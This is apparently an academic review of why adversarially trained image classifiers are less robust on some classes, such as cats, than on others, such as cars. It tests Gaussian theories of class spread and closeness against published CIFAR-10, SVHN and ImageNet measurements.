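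In their counts for 1,000 attacked cats from CIFAR-10, the network labelled 262 correctly, 254 as dogs, 139 as frogs, 113 as deer, 82 as birds, 53 as horses and only 97 as vehicles. Other animals thus accounted for 87% of the mistakes, compared with 56% if the mistakes had been spread evenly over the nine other classes. Without an attack, they accounted for 86% of 290 mistakes (own calculations), so the attack made mistakes two and a half times as common but hardly changed the share labelled as other animals. In the three-class example, the close neighbour's share of the middle class's errors also changes little, from 91% to 87%.

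Benz and colleagues found similar groupings on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes belong to 20 broader categories. Networks confused classes in the "people" category with one another, but almost never with reptiles. Benz's and Tian's groups both noticed that confusion tends to be symmetric, with cats mistaken for dogs about as often as dogs for cats.

This symmetry favours the theory based on distance over the one based on spread (own argument). If one class is more spread out than its neighbour, it should lose more inputs to that neighbour than it receives. If only distance matters, the losses should be equal, and a class should do badly because it has closer or more numerous neighbours. But the symmetry is only rough, judged from the colours and patterns of the matrices, and a moderate difference in spread could go unnoticed. At the robust optimum of the illustrative case, 4.7% of the diffuse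 class and 3.1% of the compact class cross the boundary, although the diffuse class has twice the variance.

*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* likewise attributes the class gap to unequal distances. In a two-dimensional map of a naturally trained network's features, cats lie near dogs, birds and deer and far from cars and trucks. An adversarially trained network confuses cats, dogs, birds, deer and frogs most often. The paper warns that its mapping method can distort large distances, and the agreement between the map and the confusions is only a correlation. Frogs are also hard for the theory to explain. The network often confuses them, but Xu and colleagues measured a robust error for frogs well below that of the other four classes.

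A class's error is the sum of its confusions with all other classes, so the matrix of confusions limits the worst class's error. With C classes, that error is at most √C times the matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. In the three-class example under attack, the norm is 0.160, and the close pair alone would give 0.159. This limits the worst class's error to 28%, and its actual error is 18% (own calculation). Jin and colleagues use a similar relation between matrix norms to bound the worst class's robust error on new data. Their bound contains the spectral norm of the confusions on attacked training data and a second term that depends on the model and the training data. The bound holds whatever causes the confusions, so it does not support distance over spread as the explanation.

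The stability of class rankings does not show which theory is right either. Benz and colleagues compared five adversarially trained ImageNet networks by how far each class's accuracy was above or below the network's average. The patterns had cosine similarities above 0.92, where 1 means identical up to scale. Shah and colleagues found that car was the most robust class in 10 of their 17 CIFAR-10 models. Both papers conclude that the data largely determine which classes are weak. But a class's spread and its distance from other classes are both properties of the data, so either could explain the stable rankings.

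### What makes two classes close

The Gaussian theory defines distance between classes by their means in input space, while most of the experiments use similarity in meaning or in a network's features, which can differ from it. Tian and colleagues showed this by giving the MNIST digits coloured backgrounds that some digits shared and others did not. After adversarial training, attacks mostly caused digits to be misclassified as others with the same background, even if their shapes differed. The backgrounds had much less influence on predictions for unperturbed images, and naturally trained networks remained about as accurate as before.

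This manipulates closeness more directly than swapping one class for another, because the digits themselves stayed the same. It shows that closeness determines which classes a network confuses. However, Tian and colleagues report the pattern of confusions and not how each class's error changed, so the result does not show that classes with closer neighbours have higher error rates.

They then replaced the backgrounds of the CIFAR-10 cat images with plain white at test time. Robust accuracy on cats rose from 26.2% to 40.3%, while standard accuracy rose only from 71.0% to 74.2%. Under attack, the number of cats classified as dogs fell from 254 to 136, and the number classified as planes rose from 34 to 76. White backgrounds seem to move cats away from dogs and towards planes. But they also make the cat images more alike, so a smaller spread could account for part of the gain.

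Another possibility is that similar classes share only certain kinds of features. Benz and colleagues built one data set of mainly non-robust features, which an attacker can reverse like the weak coordinates above, and another of mainly robust ones, then trained a ResNet18 on each. Accuracy differed between classes on both data sets, and they concluded that feature robustness has little to do with the gap.

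That conclusion is broader than the experiment supports. The results show that neither kind of feature is needed for a gap to appear, but the size of the gap could still change when adversarial training makes a network give up its non-robust features. In the three-class example with weak coordinates, there is a gap with or without those coordinates, but discarding them makes the standard gap about ten times as large.

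*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) describes closeness through shared robust features. Its theoretical model has three classes. Each class has one feature of its own and shares one feature with each of the other two. A feature has mean μ in the classes that have it and is zero elsewhere. Every pair of class means is therefore 2μ apart (own calculation). Since the three classes are interchangeable, nothing in the model makes one do worse than another. To represent a close pair such as cats and dogs, the model would have to let some pairs share more features than others.

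## How much of the gap comes from limited data rather than from the objective?

The Gaussian theorems describe the best linear rule for the whole population. A network is trained on only a sample, which in CIFAR-10 is 5,000 images per class, and it usually makes fewer mistakes on those images than on new ones. Each class has its own generalisation gap, which is the network's test error on that class minus its training error. The robust gap between two classes on test images equals their robust gap on training images plus the difference between their robust generalisation gaps. Attributing the training part to the objective and the rest to limited data can be badly wrong, as a Gaussian example below shows.

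### Robust accuracy on training and test images

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, adversarially trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. Its robust accuracy was 47% on test images, about 50 points lower than on training images, while its standard accuracy on test images was about 87%. Because the network resisted nearly every attack on its training images, the robust gap between classes there could only be small. If we subtract that training gap from the test gap, nearly all of the test gap would count as a generalisation effect.

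*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* describes robust overfitting, in which the training loss keeps falling late in training while the test loss rises. Researchers now often stop training earlier for this reason. In the small network that Jin and colleagues trained with ordinary adversarial training, average robust accuracy was about 54.9% on training images and 47.4% on test images, a drop of only 7.5 points. The worst class was 34.5 points below the average on test images. To match the average on training images, its accuracy would have to drop by 42 points between training and test images, 5.6 times the average drop. Even if its drop were three times the average, it would still be 19 points behind on training images (own calculations). Most of this network's class gap was therefore probably already present on the training images.

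In a larger network, the worst class differed between training and test images. This shows that generalisation gaps vary by class, though possibly not by much, because a small difference can swap two classes that are both near the bottom. After fine-tuning with methods that give extra weight to classes with low robust accuracy on the training data, the class rankings on the two sets agreed less, so some of the effect of reweighting on training images seems not to carry over to new ones.

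### How many examples robust learning needs

Schmidt and colleagues study two equally common Gaussian classes with means θ and −θ and the same standard deviation σ in every direction. The length of θ is about √d, so their model matches the one used here with η = 1 and K = 1, except that the learner has to estimate θ from n examples. The constants c and c′ below do not depend on d.

- For standard learning, a single example is enough to bring the error down to 1% with high probability, provided σ is at most c·d^(1/4).
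- For robust learning with a budget between ¼·d^(−1/4) and ¼, about c′ε²√d examples are enough under a similar limit on σ.
- If n is at most ε²σ²/(8 ln d), no learning method can get the expected robust error below ½(1 − 1/d), which is hardly better than guessing. Here θ is itself a random draw from a normal distribution.

The number of examples in the last bound grows with the variance σ² and depends directly on the dimension d only through ln d. The factor √d in the comparison with standard learning appears because Schmidt and colleagues let σ grow like d^(1/4), so σ² grows like √d.

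An attack makes learning harder because the attacker can exploit noise in the learned weights. If the weights are the average of the training examples, each multiplied by its label, they equal θ plus noise with standard deviation σ/√n in each coordinate. On a new clean input, the noise in thousands of coordinates largely cancels out. An attacker, however, can push every coordinate against the sign of its weight, including those whose weights are mostly noise. With d = 10,000, η = 1, σ = 5 and ε = 0.5, a rule learned from one example has an error below 0.01% on clean inputs and close to 100% under attack. With ten examples, the error under attack falls below 1% (own calculations).

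The proof of the lower bound uses a similar attack. After seeing n examples, the learner's best estimate of θ is a shrunken version of the examples' average. If every coordinate of that estimate is at most ε, an attacker can subtract it from inputs of one class and add it to inputs of the other. No classifier learned from those examples alone can then tell the two classes apart. The argument depends on the learner not knowing θ. Someone who knew in advance that all coordinates have equal means, as in the model of Xu and colleagues, would need far fewer examples.

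### What this implies for a diffuse class

The result does not predict a gap between the classes, because both have the same variance. It implies that a problem with two diffuse classes needs more data than one with two compact classes. Its lower bound on the average error does not determine how the error is split between the classes. For example, a classifier that always predicts the same label has a robust error of zero on one class and 100% on the other, which also averages one half. Schmidt and colleagues list as an open question whether one of the two classes must sometimes have an error much closer to 100%.

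In a linear rule, noise from limited data shortens both classes' margins equally, because the classes share the same weights (own derivation). When the weights are estimated as half the difference between the two class averages, with m examples per class, the noise in each weight has variance σ²(1 + K²)/(4m). Most of this noise comes from the diffuse class, but it affects both classes equally, so the extrapolation that a diffuse class needs K² times as many examples as a compact one fails for a linear rule.

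The classes do differ in how much accuracy on the training examples overstates accuracy on new inputs. Each example shifts the weights towards itself, which raises its own score. Before the weights are rescaled, a class with standard deviation s has an average score that is ds²/(2m) higher on its training examples than on new inputs. This difference is K² times as large for the diffuse class, or K times as large in units of each class's own spread. Accuracy on the diffuse class can therefore be much higher on the training data than on new inputs.

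The table gives approximate robust errors for d = 400, η = 1, σ = 5, K = 2 and ε = 0.25, with 50 examples per class and the boundary fixed at zero (own calculations).

| Rule and inputs | Robust error, compact class | Robust error, diffuse class |
|---|---|---|
| Rule from 50 examples per class, on those examples | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Same rule, on new inputs | 1.1% | 12.6% |
| Rule from unlimited data, on new inputs | 0.1% | 6.7% |

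The robust gap is 11.5 points on new inputs, and unlimited data would only reduce it to about 6.5 points, so more than half of it would remain. Subtracting the gap on the training examples, which is below half a point, would wrongly attribute almost the whole gap to limited data. Training error underestimates the error at the population optimum, and in this model it does so most for the diffuse class. The same caution applies to the wide network above, which fitted nearly all of its training images.

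### A bound on the worst class's robust error

Jin and colleagues' bound from the previous section covers non-linear networks and any number of classes. Let M be the confusion matrix under attack, with one column for each true class and zeros on the diagonal. The largest column sum of M is then the worst class's robust error. The spectral norm ‖M‖₂ is large when the errors concentrate in a few classes or pairs of classes.

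The proof extends an existing bound for classifiers with randomly perturbed weights. For these, the confusion matrix on the training data is close to the one for the population if the perturbed weights stay close to a distribution chosen before training. Jin and colleagues then take four steps:

1. They choose perturbations so small that no output changes by more than a quarter of a fixed lead, a. This lets them replace the random classifier with the trained network, at the price of counting a training input as an error unless its correct class leads by more than a.
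2. They express the distance between the two weight distributions through the norms of the network's weight matrices.
3. They account for the attack by increasing the largest allowed input length from B to B + ε.
4. They convert the spectral norm into the largest column sum, which costs a factor ν of at most √C for C classes.

If the smallest class has m training examples and the network has N layers, the result is that, with probability at least 1 − p, the worst class's robust error is at most

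ν‖M_train‖₂ + O( √( ν²C·(Φ + ln(Nm/p)) / ((m − 8C)a²) ) ).

Φ grows with the input length, the depth and width of the network, and the norms of its weights. The theorem assumes a fully connected ReLU network, inputs of bounded length, independent training examples, and perturbations bounded in the Euclidean norm. Most of the experiments use the maximum norm instead.

This bounds the worst class's error but does not explain it. The only information about the classes in the second term is the size of the smallest one, so on balanced data the term is the same for cats and cars. The term is also far too large to be informative. An error rate cannot exceed 1, but for 18 layers of 512 units and 5,000 images per class, the term exceeds 100 even with the most favourable weight norms, if the unstated constant is 1 (own calculation).

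Jin and colleagues argue that ν is close to 1 in practice, because it averaged 1.06 and never exceeded 1.16 in a million random confusion matrices with ten classes. But random matrices tend to have similar column sums. If all the errors come from one class and are spread evenly over the other nine, ν is 3 (own calculation), so the conversion is loosest when the classes are most unequal.

### More data compared with a different objective

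Jin and colleagues turned the first term into a training penalty on the spectral norm. They applied it to networks trained with and without extra images generated by a diffusion model. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, in per cent. The last column is the report's own calculation.

| Network and training | Added images | Average | Worst class | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
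| WideResNet-34-10, TRADES | none | 52.51 | 23.20 | 29.3 |
| Same network, fine-tuned with the penalty | none | 53.46 | 36.30 | 17.2 |
| WideResNet-28-10, trained by other researchers | 1 million | 61.04 | 33.80 | 27.2 |
| Same network, fine-tuned with the penalty | 1 million | 60.53 | 37.80 | 22.7 |

The network trained with a million added images has an average accuracy 8.5 points higher than the TRADES network's, but the gap between its average and worst-class accuracy is only 2.1 points smaller. Two epochs of fine-tuning with the penalty reduced that gap by 12.1 points without new images. The fine-tuned network also has higher worst-class accuracy than the network trained with the added images.

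These figures suggest that the objective matters more than the amount of data, but the two unpenalised networks differ in depth and training method as well as data, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of data. Generated images are also no substitute for new photographs, because a generator can only reproduce what it learned from its own training images, and it may do so less well for hard classes. The comparison before and after fine-tuning is better controlled, although the penalty may also affect overfitting. In the small networks, the average difference between training and test robust accuracy was 6.1 points with TRADES and 5.5 points with the penalty. The worst class's robust accuracy rose from 20.7% to 33.8%, far more than the 0.6-point fall in that average difference would suggest.

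Zhao and colleagues also changed the training labels while keeping the images the same. For hard classes, they moved 5% of each label's probability to the wrong classes, and for easy classes 35%, instead of 20% for all classes. Robust accuracy on the two hardest classes rose by 6.0 and 8.2 points, to 30.2% and 39.1%, while the average rose by only 0.2 points (own calculations). However, a better average doesn't always bring a similar improvement in balance between classes. Amerehi and Healy (2025) report in *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* that improved labelling increased robustness by 53.50% but reduced class imbalances by only 5.73%.

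In theory, more data can even widen some gaps. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) compares the standard test errors of robust and naturally trained models in two simple classification problems. The difference grows with the sample size and then levels off when the attacker is strong, but grows and then shrinks when the attacker is weak. This result concerns average errors, but it is a reason not to assume that more data will steadily narrow a gap between classes.

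### Non-linear networks and the course of training

How much data a class needs also depends on the type of classifier. Schmidt and colleagues show this with inputs whose coordinates are all +1 or −1, each matching the class's pattern slightly more often than not. A linear classifier again needs many more examples for robust learning than for standard learning. A classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 needs only one example, because rounding undoes any attack with a budget below 1. Adding a similar thresholding layer to networks greatly reduced the number of examples they needed for robustness on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. The sample sizes predicted by a linear theory therefore do not necessarily apply to networks.

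Zhao and colleagues state as a corollary that if training treats a hard and an easy class equally, a deep network will have a larger error on the hard class. They extend this result from the linear analyses by Xu's and Ma's groups and don't derive it from how networks learn. Their theorem on label softening builds on this corollary.

*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* argues that the gap arises during training because networks tend to take shortcuts and concentrate on classes that are easy to learn, which an objective based on average risk does not correct. The claim is plausible, but the evidence for it is the final difference between classes, which the other theories also predict. Tracking how the gap develops during training would be a better test. Tian and colleagues plotted each class's robust accuracy on test images and found that the gap on ImageNet grew over the epochs. That network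 was trained in three stages, so the growth may reflect the changes between stages. Without matching curves for the training images, it is also unclear whether the weak classes were learning more slowly or overfitting more.

### How to separate the two parts

None of these experiments separates the effect of limited data from that of the objective. Separating them would require training the same network with the same objective on class-balanced samples of increasing size. Each class's robust error would then have to be measured at every sample size, on both training and new images, under the same strong attack. Schmidt and colleagues used nested samples of this kind, but to study average accuracy. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, they found that standard accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

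One would then estimate the level that each class's test error approaches as the training set grows. The differences between these levels are the part of the gap that more data would not remove, and the rest of the measured gap comes from limited data. These differences would also reflect the limits of the network and the optimiser, so the experiment should be repeated with a second objective, such as one that minimises the worst class's error. With 1,000 test images per class and accuracies near 50%, the difference between two classes has a sampling error of about 2 points (own calculation), so measuring small effects would require a larger test set and several training runs.

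An image generator could serve as an artificial population for this test, since CIFAR-10 is too small. Researchers could train one network on 50,000 generated images and another on 50 million, then test both on new ones. Because all the images would come from the same source, the difference in class gap between the two networks would directly measure the effect of sample size, at least for that population.

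## How well do the models predict the gaps measured in image classifiers?

### Does the easier class become more accurate?

Corollary 1 predicts that adversarial training lowers the standard error of the easier class and raises that of the harder one. This prediction is the simplest to check because it needs no fitted constants. The CIFAR-10 measurements of Xu and colleagues contradict the first half, because standard error rose in every class. It also rose in all ten classes with a larger network (WRN28), including from 1.9% to 4.9% for cars. On SVHN it rose for all ten digits, including from 2.7% to 6.2% for the digit 1, the easiest.

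The extended model with weak features (Theorem 3) can account for this, because losing those features can hurt the easier class more than the boundary shift helps it. It still predicts that error rises more for the harder class. If we measure difficulty by natural standard error, this prediction holds for 38 of the 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes in the smaller network, 39 in the larger one, and 34 of the 45 pairs of digits (own counts), compared with about half expected by chance.

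Xu and colleagues added the weak features to fit the general rise, so that rise doesn't count as a successful prediction. Any theory in which hard classes lose more accuracy would also match the pair counts. Natural difficulty also fails to explain some large differences. After natural training, the digits 0 and 6 both had a standard error of 3.6%, but after adversarial training their errors were 8.8% and 13.3%. Tian and colleagues found that attacks often make networks misclassify 6 as 8, so the similarity between those digits may explain the difference.

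The robustness coefficient of TRADES provides a second check on direction. In the two-Gaussian model, a larger coefficient moves the boundary further towards the diffuse class (own derivation). Xu and colleagues trained two networks on each of two data sets, using coefficients of both 1 and 6. In all four cases, the larger coefficient widened the gap between the worst class's error and the average error, for both standard and robust error. On CIFAR-10 with the smaller network, this gap grew from 16.6 to 19.5 points in standard error and from 27.0 to 28.3 in robust error (own calculations).

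### Does the wider gap only reflect lower accuracy?

A gap in percentage points tends to widen when every class becomes less accurate, even if nothing changes in how the classes compare. The Gaussian model offers a way to remove this effect. Inverting its error formula turns each class's standard error into a standardised margin,

m = −Φ⁻¹(standard error).

Between natural and adversarial training, the margin falls from 1.21 to 0.39 for cats and from 2.10 to 1.55 for cars. The difference between the two margins therefore grows by 30%, from 0.89 to 1.16, while the accuracy gap in percentage points triples (own calculations).

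The conversion assumes that each class's scores follow a normal distribution and that a single boundary separates the class from everything else. Neither is true of a ten-class network, and other scales give different results. The table compares four of them, and its last column shows how much the standard deviation over all ten classes grew (own calculations).

| Scale | Cat–car difference, natural | Cat–car difference, adversarial | Growth factor, cat–car | Growth factor, spread over ten classes |
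|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error, in points | 9.5 | 28.7 | 3.02 | 3.34 |
| Standardised margin | 0.89 | 1.16 | 1.30 | 1.55 |
| Log odds of an error | 1.94 | 2.11 | 1.09 | 1.30 |
| Logarithm of the error | 1.84 | 1.74 | 0.95 | 1.15 |

Whether the gap between cat and car grew depends on the scale used to measure it. The growth in their margin difference is only about twice its sampling error, because the natural network misclassified only 18 of the 1,000 test images of cars. The spread across all ten classes grew on every scale, so lower accuracy explains much of the wider gap but not all of it.

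One can estimate the two parts by assuming that adversarial training reduced every class's margin by 0.56, the average reduction over the ten classes. The gap between cat and car would then have grown from 9.5 to 19.6 points instead of 28.7, so roughly half of the growth would have occurred without unequal reductions in margin (own calculation).

The actual losses were between 0.67 and 0.82 for cat, bird, deer and dog, and between 0.29 and 0.56 for the other six classes. Before adversarial training, bird and deer had margins of 1.52 and 1.55, close to the average of 1.62. Their large losses are the clearest sign in these data that adversarial training affects some classes more than their natural accuracy would suggest.

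The TRADES comparison is less convincing in margin units. When the coefficient increases from 1 to 6 in the smaller CIFAR-10 network, the worst class's shortfall in standard error rises from 0.56 to 0.58, and its shortfall in robust error falls from 0.83 to 0.78 (own calculations). Whether the robust shortfall grows or shrinks depends on whether one counts errors or margins.

### What two Gaussians fitted to cat and car predict

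A stricter test asks whether the model gives the right size of gap. The natural errors of two classes are enough to fix its main constant, the ratio K of their standard deviations. At the natural optimum, the standardised margins u of the compact class and v of the diffuse class satisfy u² − v² = 2 ln K. With cars as the compact class and cats as the diffuse class,

2 ln K = 2.10² − 1.21² ≈ 2.93, so K ≈ 4.3.

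The robust optimum satisfies the same equation, with the margins that remain under attack in place of u and v. Call them u′ and v′. Since v′² cannot be negative,

u′² = v′² + 2 ln K ≥ 2 ln K.

The compact class's robust error is Φ(−u′), so it cannot exceed Φ(−√(2 ln K)), whatever the budget, the dimension or the distance between the means. For K = 4.3, this limit is about 4%. The measured robust error for cars is 34.3%, about eight times the limit (own derivation and calculations).

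The model fits cats, the diffuse class, more closely than cars. As the perturbation budget approaches η, the largest value the theorems allow, the model's standard error for cats rises to 33%, near the measured 34.8%, and its robust error rises to 66%, well below the measured 82.7%. At that budget, the model's standard error for cars is below one in a million, while the measured figure is 6.1% (own calculations).

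The model still fits poorly when cars are paired with ships, the class with the closest natural error. That pairing gives K ≈ 1.7 and a ceiling of 15%. Adding weak features doesn't change the ceiling, which depends only on K, because the extended model gives every coordinate the same K. The ceiling would rise if the two classes differed less in spread along the features that survive an attack than along those that don't (own derivation).

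Much of the mismatch comes from applying a two-class model to a ten-class task. With two equally common classes, a rule that always predicts the same class has an average robust error of 50%, so no optimal rule can do worse. The measured average for cat and car is 58.5%, which no two-class optimum can produce, whether or not the classes are Gaussian. Networks also seldom mistake attacked cats for vehicles, so the boundary between cats and cars explains few of the errors on cats. A fairer test would fit K to networks trained on two classes, such as those that Lee and colleagues trained on birds and deer.

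The model also accounts for a puzzling result. When Xu and colleagues increased the training weight on the boundary error of deer up to 4.5 times, the boundary error fell but the standard error rose. In the Gaussian model, moving the boundary away from a class always lowers its standard error, but lowers its boundary error only if the class's margin is more than half the distance the attack covers. Otherwise, the move creates more correctly classified images within the attacker's reach than it takes out of reach. For deer, the standardised margin is 0.81 and half the attack distance is 0.74, so moving the boundary away would barely reduce the boundary error. For cats, the figures are 0.39 and 0.67, so the boundary error would rise (own calculations). Training that targets the boundary error of a class with so small a margin therefore gains little from moving the boundary away, and may even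 move it closer.

By contrast, increasing the training budget for deer to as much as 2.5 times its original size lowered boundary error and robust error without raising standard error. The boundary shift described earlier would produce this result.

### Do distance and variance rank the classes?

A model that mispredicts the size of the accuracy gaps might still rank the classes correctly. Lee and colleagues tested this for the two main candidate explanations, closeness to other classes and unequal spread. They trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with TRADES and used the output of the last hidden layer as each image's features. They measured a class's distance as the average distance from its feature mean to the means of the other nine classes, and its variance as the average squared distance of its images' features from their own mean. Accuracy under a strong attack was higher for classes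 farther from the others and showed no apparent relation to variance.

The result favours distance over variance as a predictor, but several features of the test weaken that evidence. Lee and colleagues measured distances in networks that had already undergone adversarial training, so the distances are partly a product of the training whose effects they are meant to explain. A network that cannot tell cats from dogs under attack will tend to place their features close together, whatever the reason for its failure. However, Lee and colleagues measured variance in the same features, so this objection alone does not explain why only distance tracked accuracy.

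The variance theory also doesn't predict a simple correlation with variance. In the Gaussian model, doubling both a class's spread and its margin leaves its error unchanged. Features also have no fixed scale. If a network produces longer feature vectors for images it classifies confidently, easy classes will show a larger variance, which could hide an effect of spread in the original images. With only ten classes, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so a moderate effect of variance could easily go unnoticed.

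Average distance is a loose measure even for the distance theory, in which a single close neighbour causes most of a class's errors. In the earlier example with class means at −5, 0 and 3, the average distances to the other two classes are 6.5, 4 and 5.5. The average for the class at 3 is closer to that of the class at −5 than to that of the middle class, but its standard error is close to the middle class's and far from that of the class at −5. Distance to the nearest class would match the errors better (own calculation).

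### Predictors fixed before adversarial training

The simplest predictor that avoids the circularity is each class's error on unperturbed images after natural training. Its rank correlation with robust error after adversarial training is 0.93 for the smaller CIFAR-10 network, 0.85 for the larger one and 0.77 for SVHN, where 1 means identical rankings (own calculations). This suggests that whatever makes a class weak under attack largely shows up in its error after natural training. But a wider spread within a class and a smaller distance between classes would both raise that error, so the correlations can't show which is responsible.

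A more specific test would use features from a naturally trained network. The map in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* uses such features, but it allows only a comparison by eye, and there is no similar map for variance. Researchers could repeat Lee and colleagues' test without its main flaw by measuring both quantities in these features and correlating them with robust accuracy.

Distances between the images themselves are also fixed in advance, but at the usual budget they predict no gap. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured the maximum-norm distance from each image to the nearest image of another class. The smallest such distance within the CIFAR-10 training set was 0.212, nearly seven times the budget of 0.031. For SVHN it was 0.094, after three duplicate or noisy examples were removed. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*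 (2020) gives a smallest distance of 0.27 for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can make two images indistinguishable only if they are less than twice the budget, or 0.063, apart. Some classifier could therefore resist every attack on every training image. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) computes lower bounds on any classifier's error, including one for each pair of classes, from conflicts, which are sets of images from different classes that an attacker can make indistinguishable. At 8/255, those bounds must be zero for every pair of CIFAR-10 classes (own inference from the distances above). At larger budgets, the paper found that conflicts between two images gave practically the same bound as conflicts among three or four, which supports describing the problem pair by pair.

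*It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, reports a similar discrepancy for whole distributions. The minimum robust errors estimated from the distance between classes in MNIST and CIFAR-10 are lower than the errors of the best trained defences. These results do not contradict the Gaussian theorems, which concern linear rules, but they suggest that a network's gap depends on which classifiers it can learn from its data, as well as on the data and the objective.

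Large distances between sampled images do not rule out that the classes overlap in the population (own argument). In thousands of dimensions, two random images are usually far apart even if they come from the same distribution.

### The distance theory on other data sets

DAFA, which takes weight mainly from similar classes, gives an indirect test beyond CIFAR-10. If similarity to other classes causes the weakness, DAFA should help the worst class where methods based on other criteria do not. On STL-10, it raised the worst class's robust accuracy from 7.7% to 10.7%, while four other methods left it between 3.2% and 7.9%. On CIFAR-100, it raised the worst class from 1.3% to 2.3%, which amounts to one image because each class has only 100 test images.

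In the three-class Gaussian example, this remedy stops helping once a neighbour becomes the worst class. Lee and colleagues varied how strongly DAFA shifts weight between classes. As they raised the strength from 0.5 to 2 in steps of 0.5, the worst class's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 26.1% to 30.5% and then 32.0%, before falling to 29.3%. The average fell steadily from 49.5% to 47.4%. This pattern fits the example, although too strong a shift could also disturb training in other ways.

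### Certified robustness of single classes

The robust errors used so far to test the theories were measured by attacking the classifiers. If the standard attacks merely worked better on some classes, part of the measured gap would be an artefact. Certified scores offer a check because they don't depend on finding an attack.

Xu and colleagues applied randomised smoothing to CIFAR-10 with a Euclidean budget of 0.5. Cats and dogs again had high standard and robust errors, while cars and ships had low ones. Smoothing does not train on attacked images, so the gap does not depend on doing so.

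Shah and colleagues used confidence to score each CIFAR-10 class in 17 models. An image scores zero if the model misclassifies it. Otherwise, its score is √(π/2) ≈ 1.25 times the difference between the model's confidence in the correct class and its confidence in the next most likely class. A class's score is the average over its images. In all 17 models, the four lowest-scoring classes were cat, dog, deer and bird (own count). Their average score across the models was 0.20, compared with 0.36 for the other six. Xu and colleagues measured the highest robust errors in the same four classes, so this grouping holds despite changes in norm, training method and test.

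Horse was the most robust class in five of the models. This is hard for the distance theory to explain if animals are just assumed to be close to one another, since a horse looks more like a deer than a car does. The theory needs measured distances for such cases.

Shah and colleagues also conclude that more robust models have wider gaps between classes, but as with standard error, the result depends on whether the gap is measured in absolute or relative terms. They measure it as the difference between the highest and lowest class scores, which has a rank correlation of 0.90 with the average score. They also report the Gini coefficient, which measures the differences between classes relative to the average. It falls as the average score rises, with a rank correlation of −0.81 (own calculations).

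Confidence also complicates the comparison, because a model with low confidence receives low scores for every class and so appears fairer. Two of the models have nearly the same robust accuracy, 73.7% and 72.9%, but their average scores are 0.105 and 0.488, and their differences between the best and worst class are 0.11 and 0.43. When measured robust accuracy replaces the average score, the correlation with the absolute gap drops from 0.90 to 0.60 (own calculation).

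On ImageNet, the five models that Shah and colleagues tested had differences of 1.13 to 1.23 between the best and worst class, close to the maximum possible 1.25. Two had at least one class with a score of 0.000. But the measure depends only on the two most extreme of a thousand classes, so it can hardly distinguish between models.

### Predictions and outcomes

The table sets each theory against the measurements that test it most directly. It also includes results from earlier sections.

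| Theory | Prediction | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal spread, boundary shift only | The easier class's standard error falls | Class errors on CIFAR-10 (two networks) and SVHN | Failed: it rose for every class |
| Unequal spread with weak features | The harder class's standard error rises more | The same errors, compared in pairs | Held for 34 to 39 of 45 pairs, but other theories predict this too |
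| Unequal spread, size of the gap | The robust error for cars is at most about 4% | Two-Gaussian model fitted to the natural errors of cat and car | Failed: 34.3%, though the task has ten classes |
| Unequal spread, ranking | More spread-out classes are less accurate | Feature variance in TRADES networks | No apparent relation, with only ten classes |
| Closeness to other classes, ranking | Classes with closer neighbours are less accurate | Feature distance in TRADES networks | Held, but adversarial training shapes the distances |
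| Closeness to other classes, change of neighbours | A class becomes easier among dissimilar classes | Cats among other animals or among vehicles | Held, though the swap changed more than distance |
| Larger training budget | Robust accuracy becomes more unequal | Networks trained at four budgets | Held for the variance, but much of the rise under strong attacks is arithmetic |
| Unequal class sizes | Equally common classes of equal spread show no gap | CIFAR-10, which is balanced | A large gap remains, so class size cannot be its cause there |
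| Limited data | The gap narrows as the training set grows | Networks with and without a million generated images | Slightly narrower, but the networks also differed in other ways |
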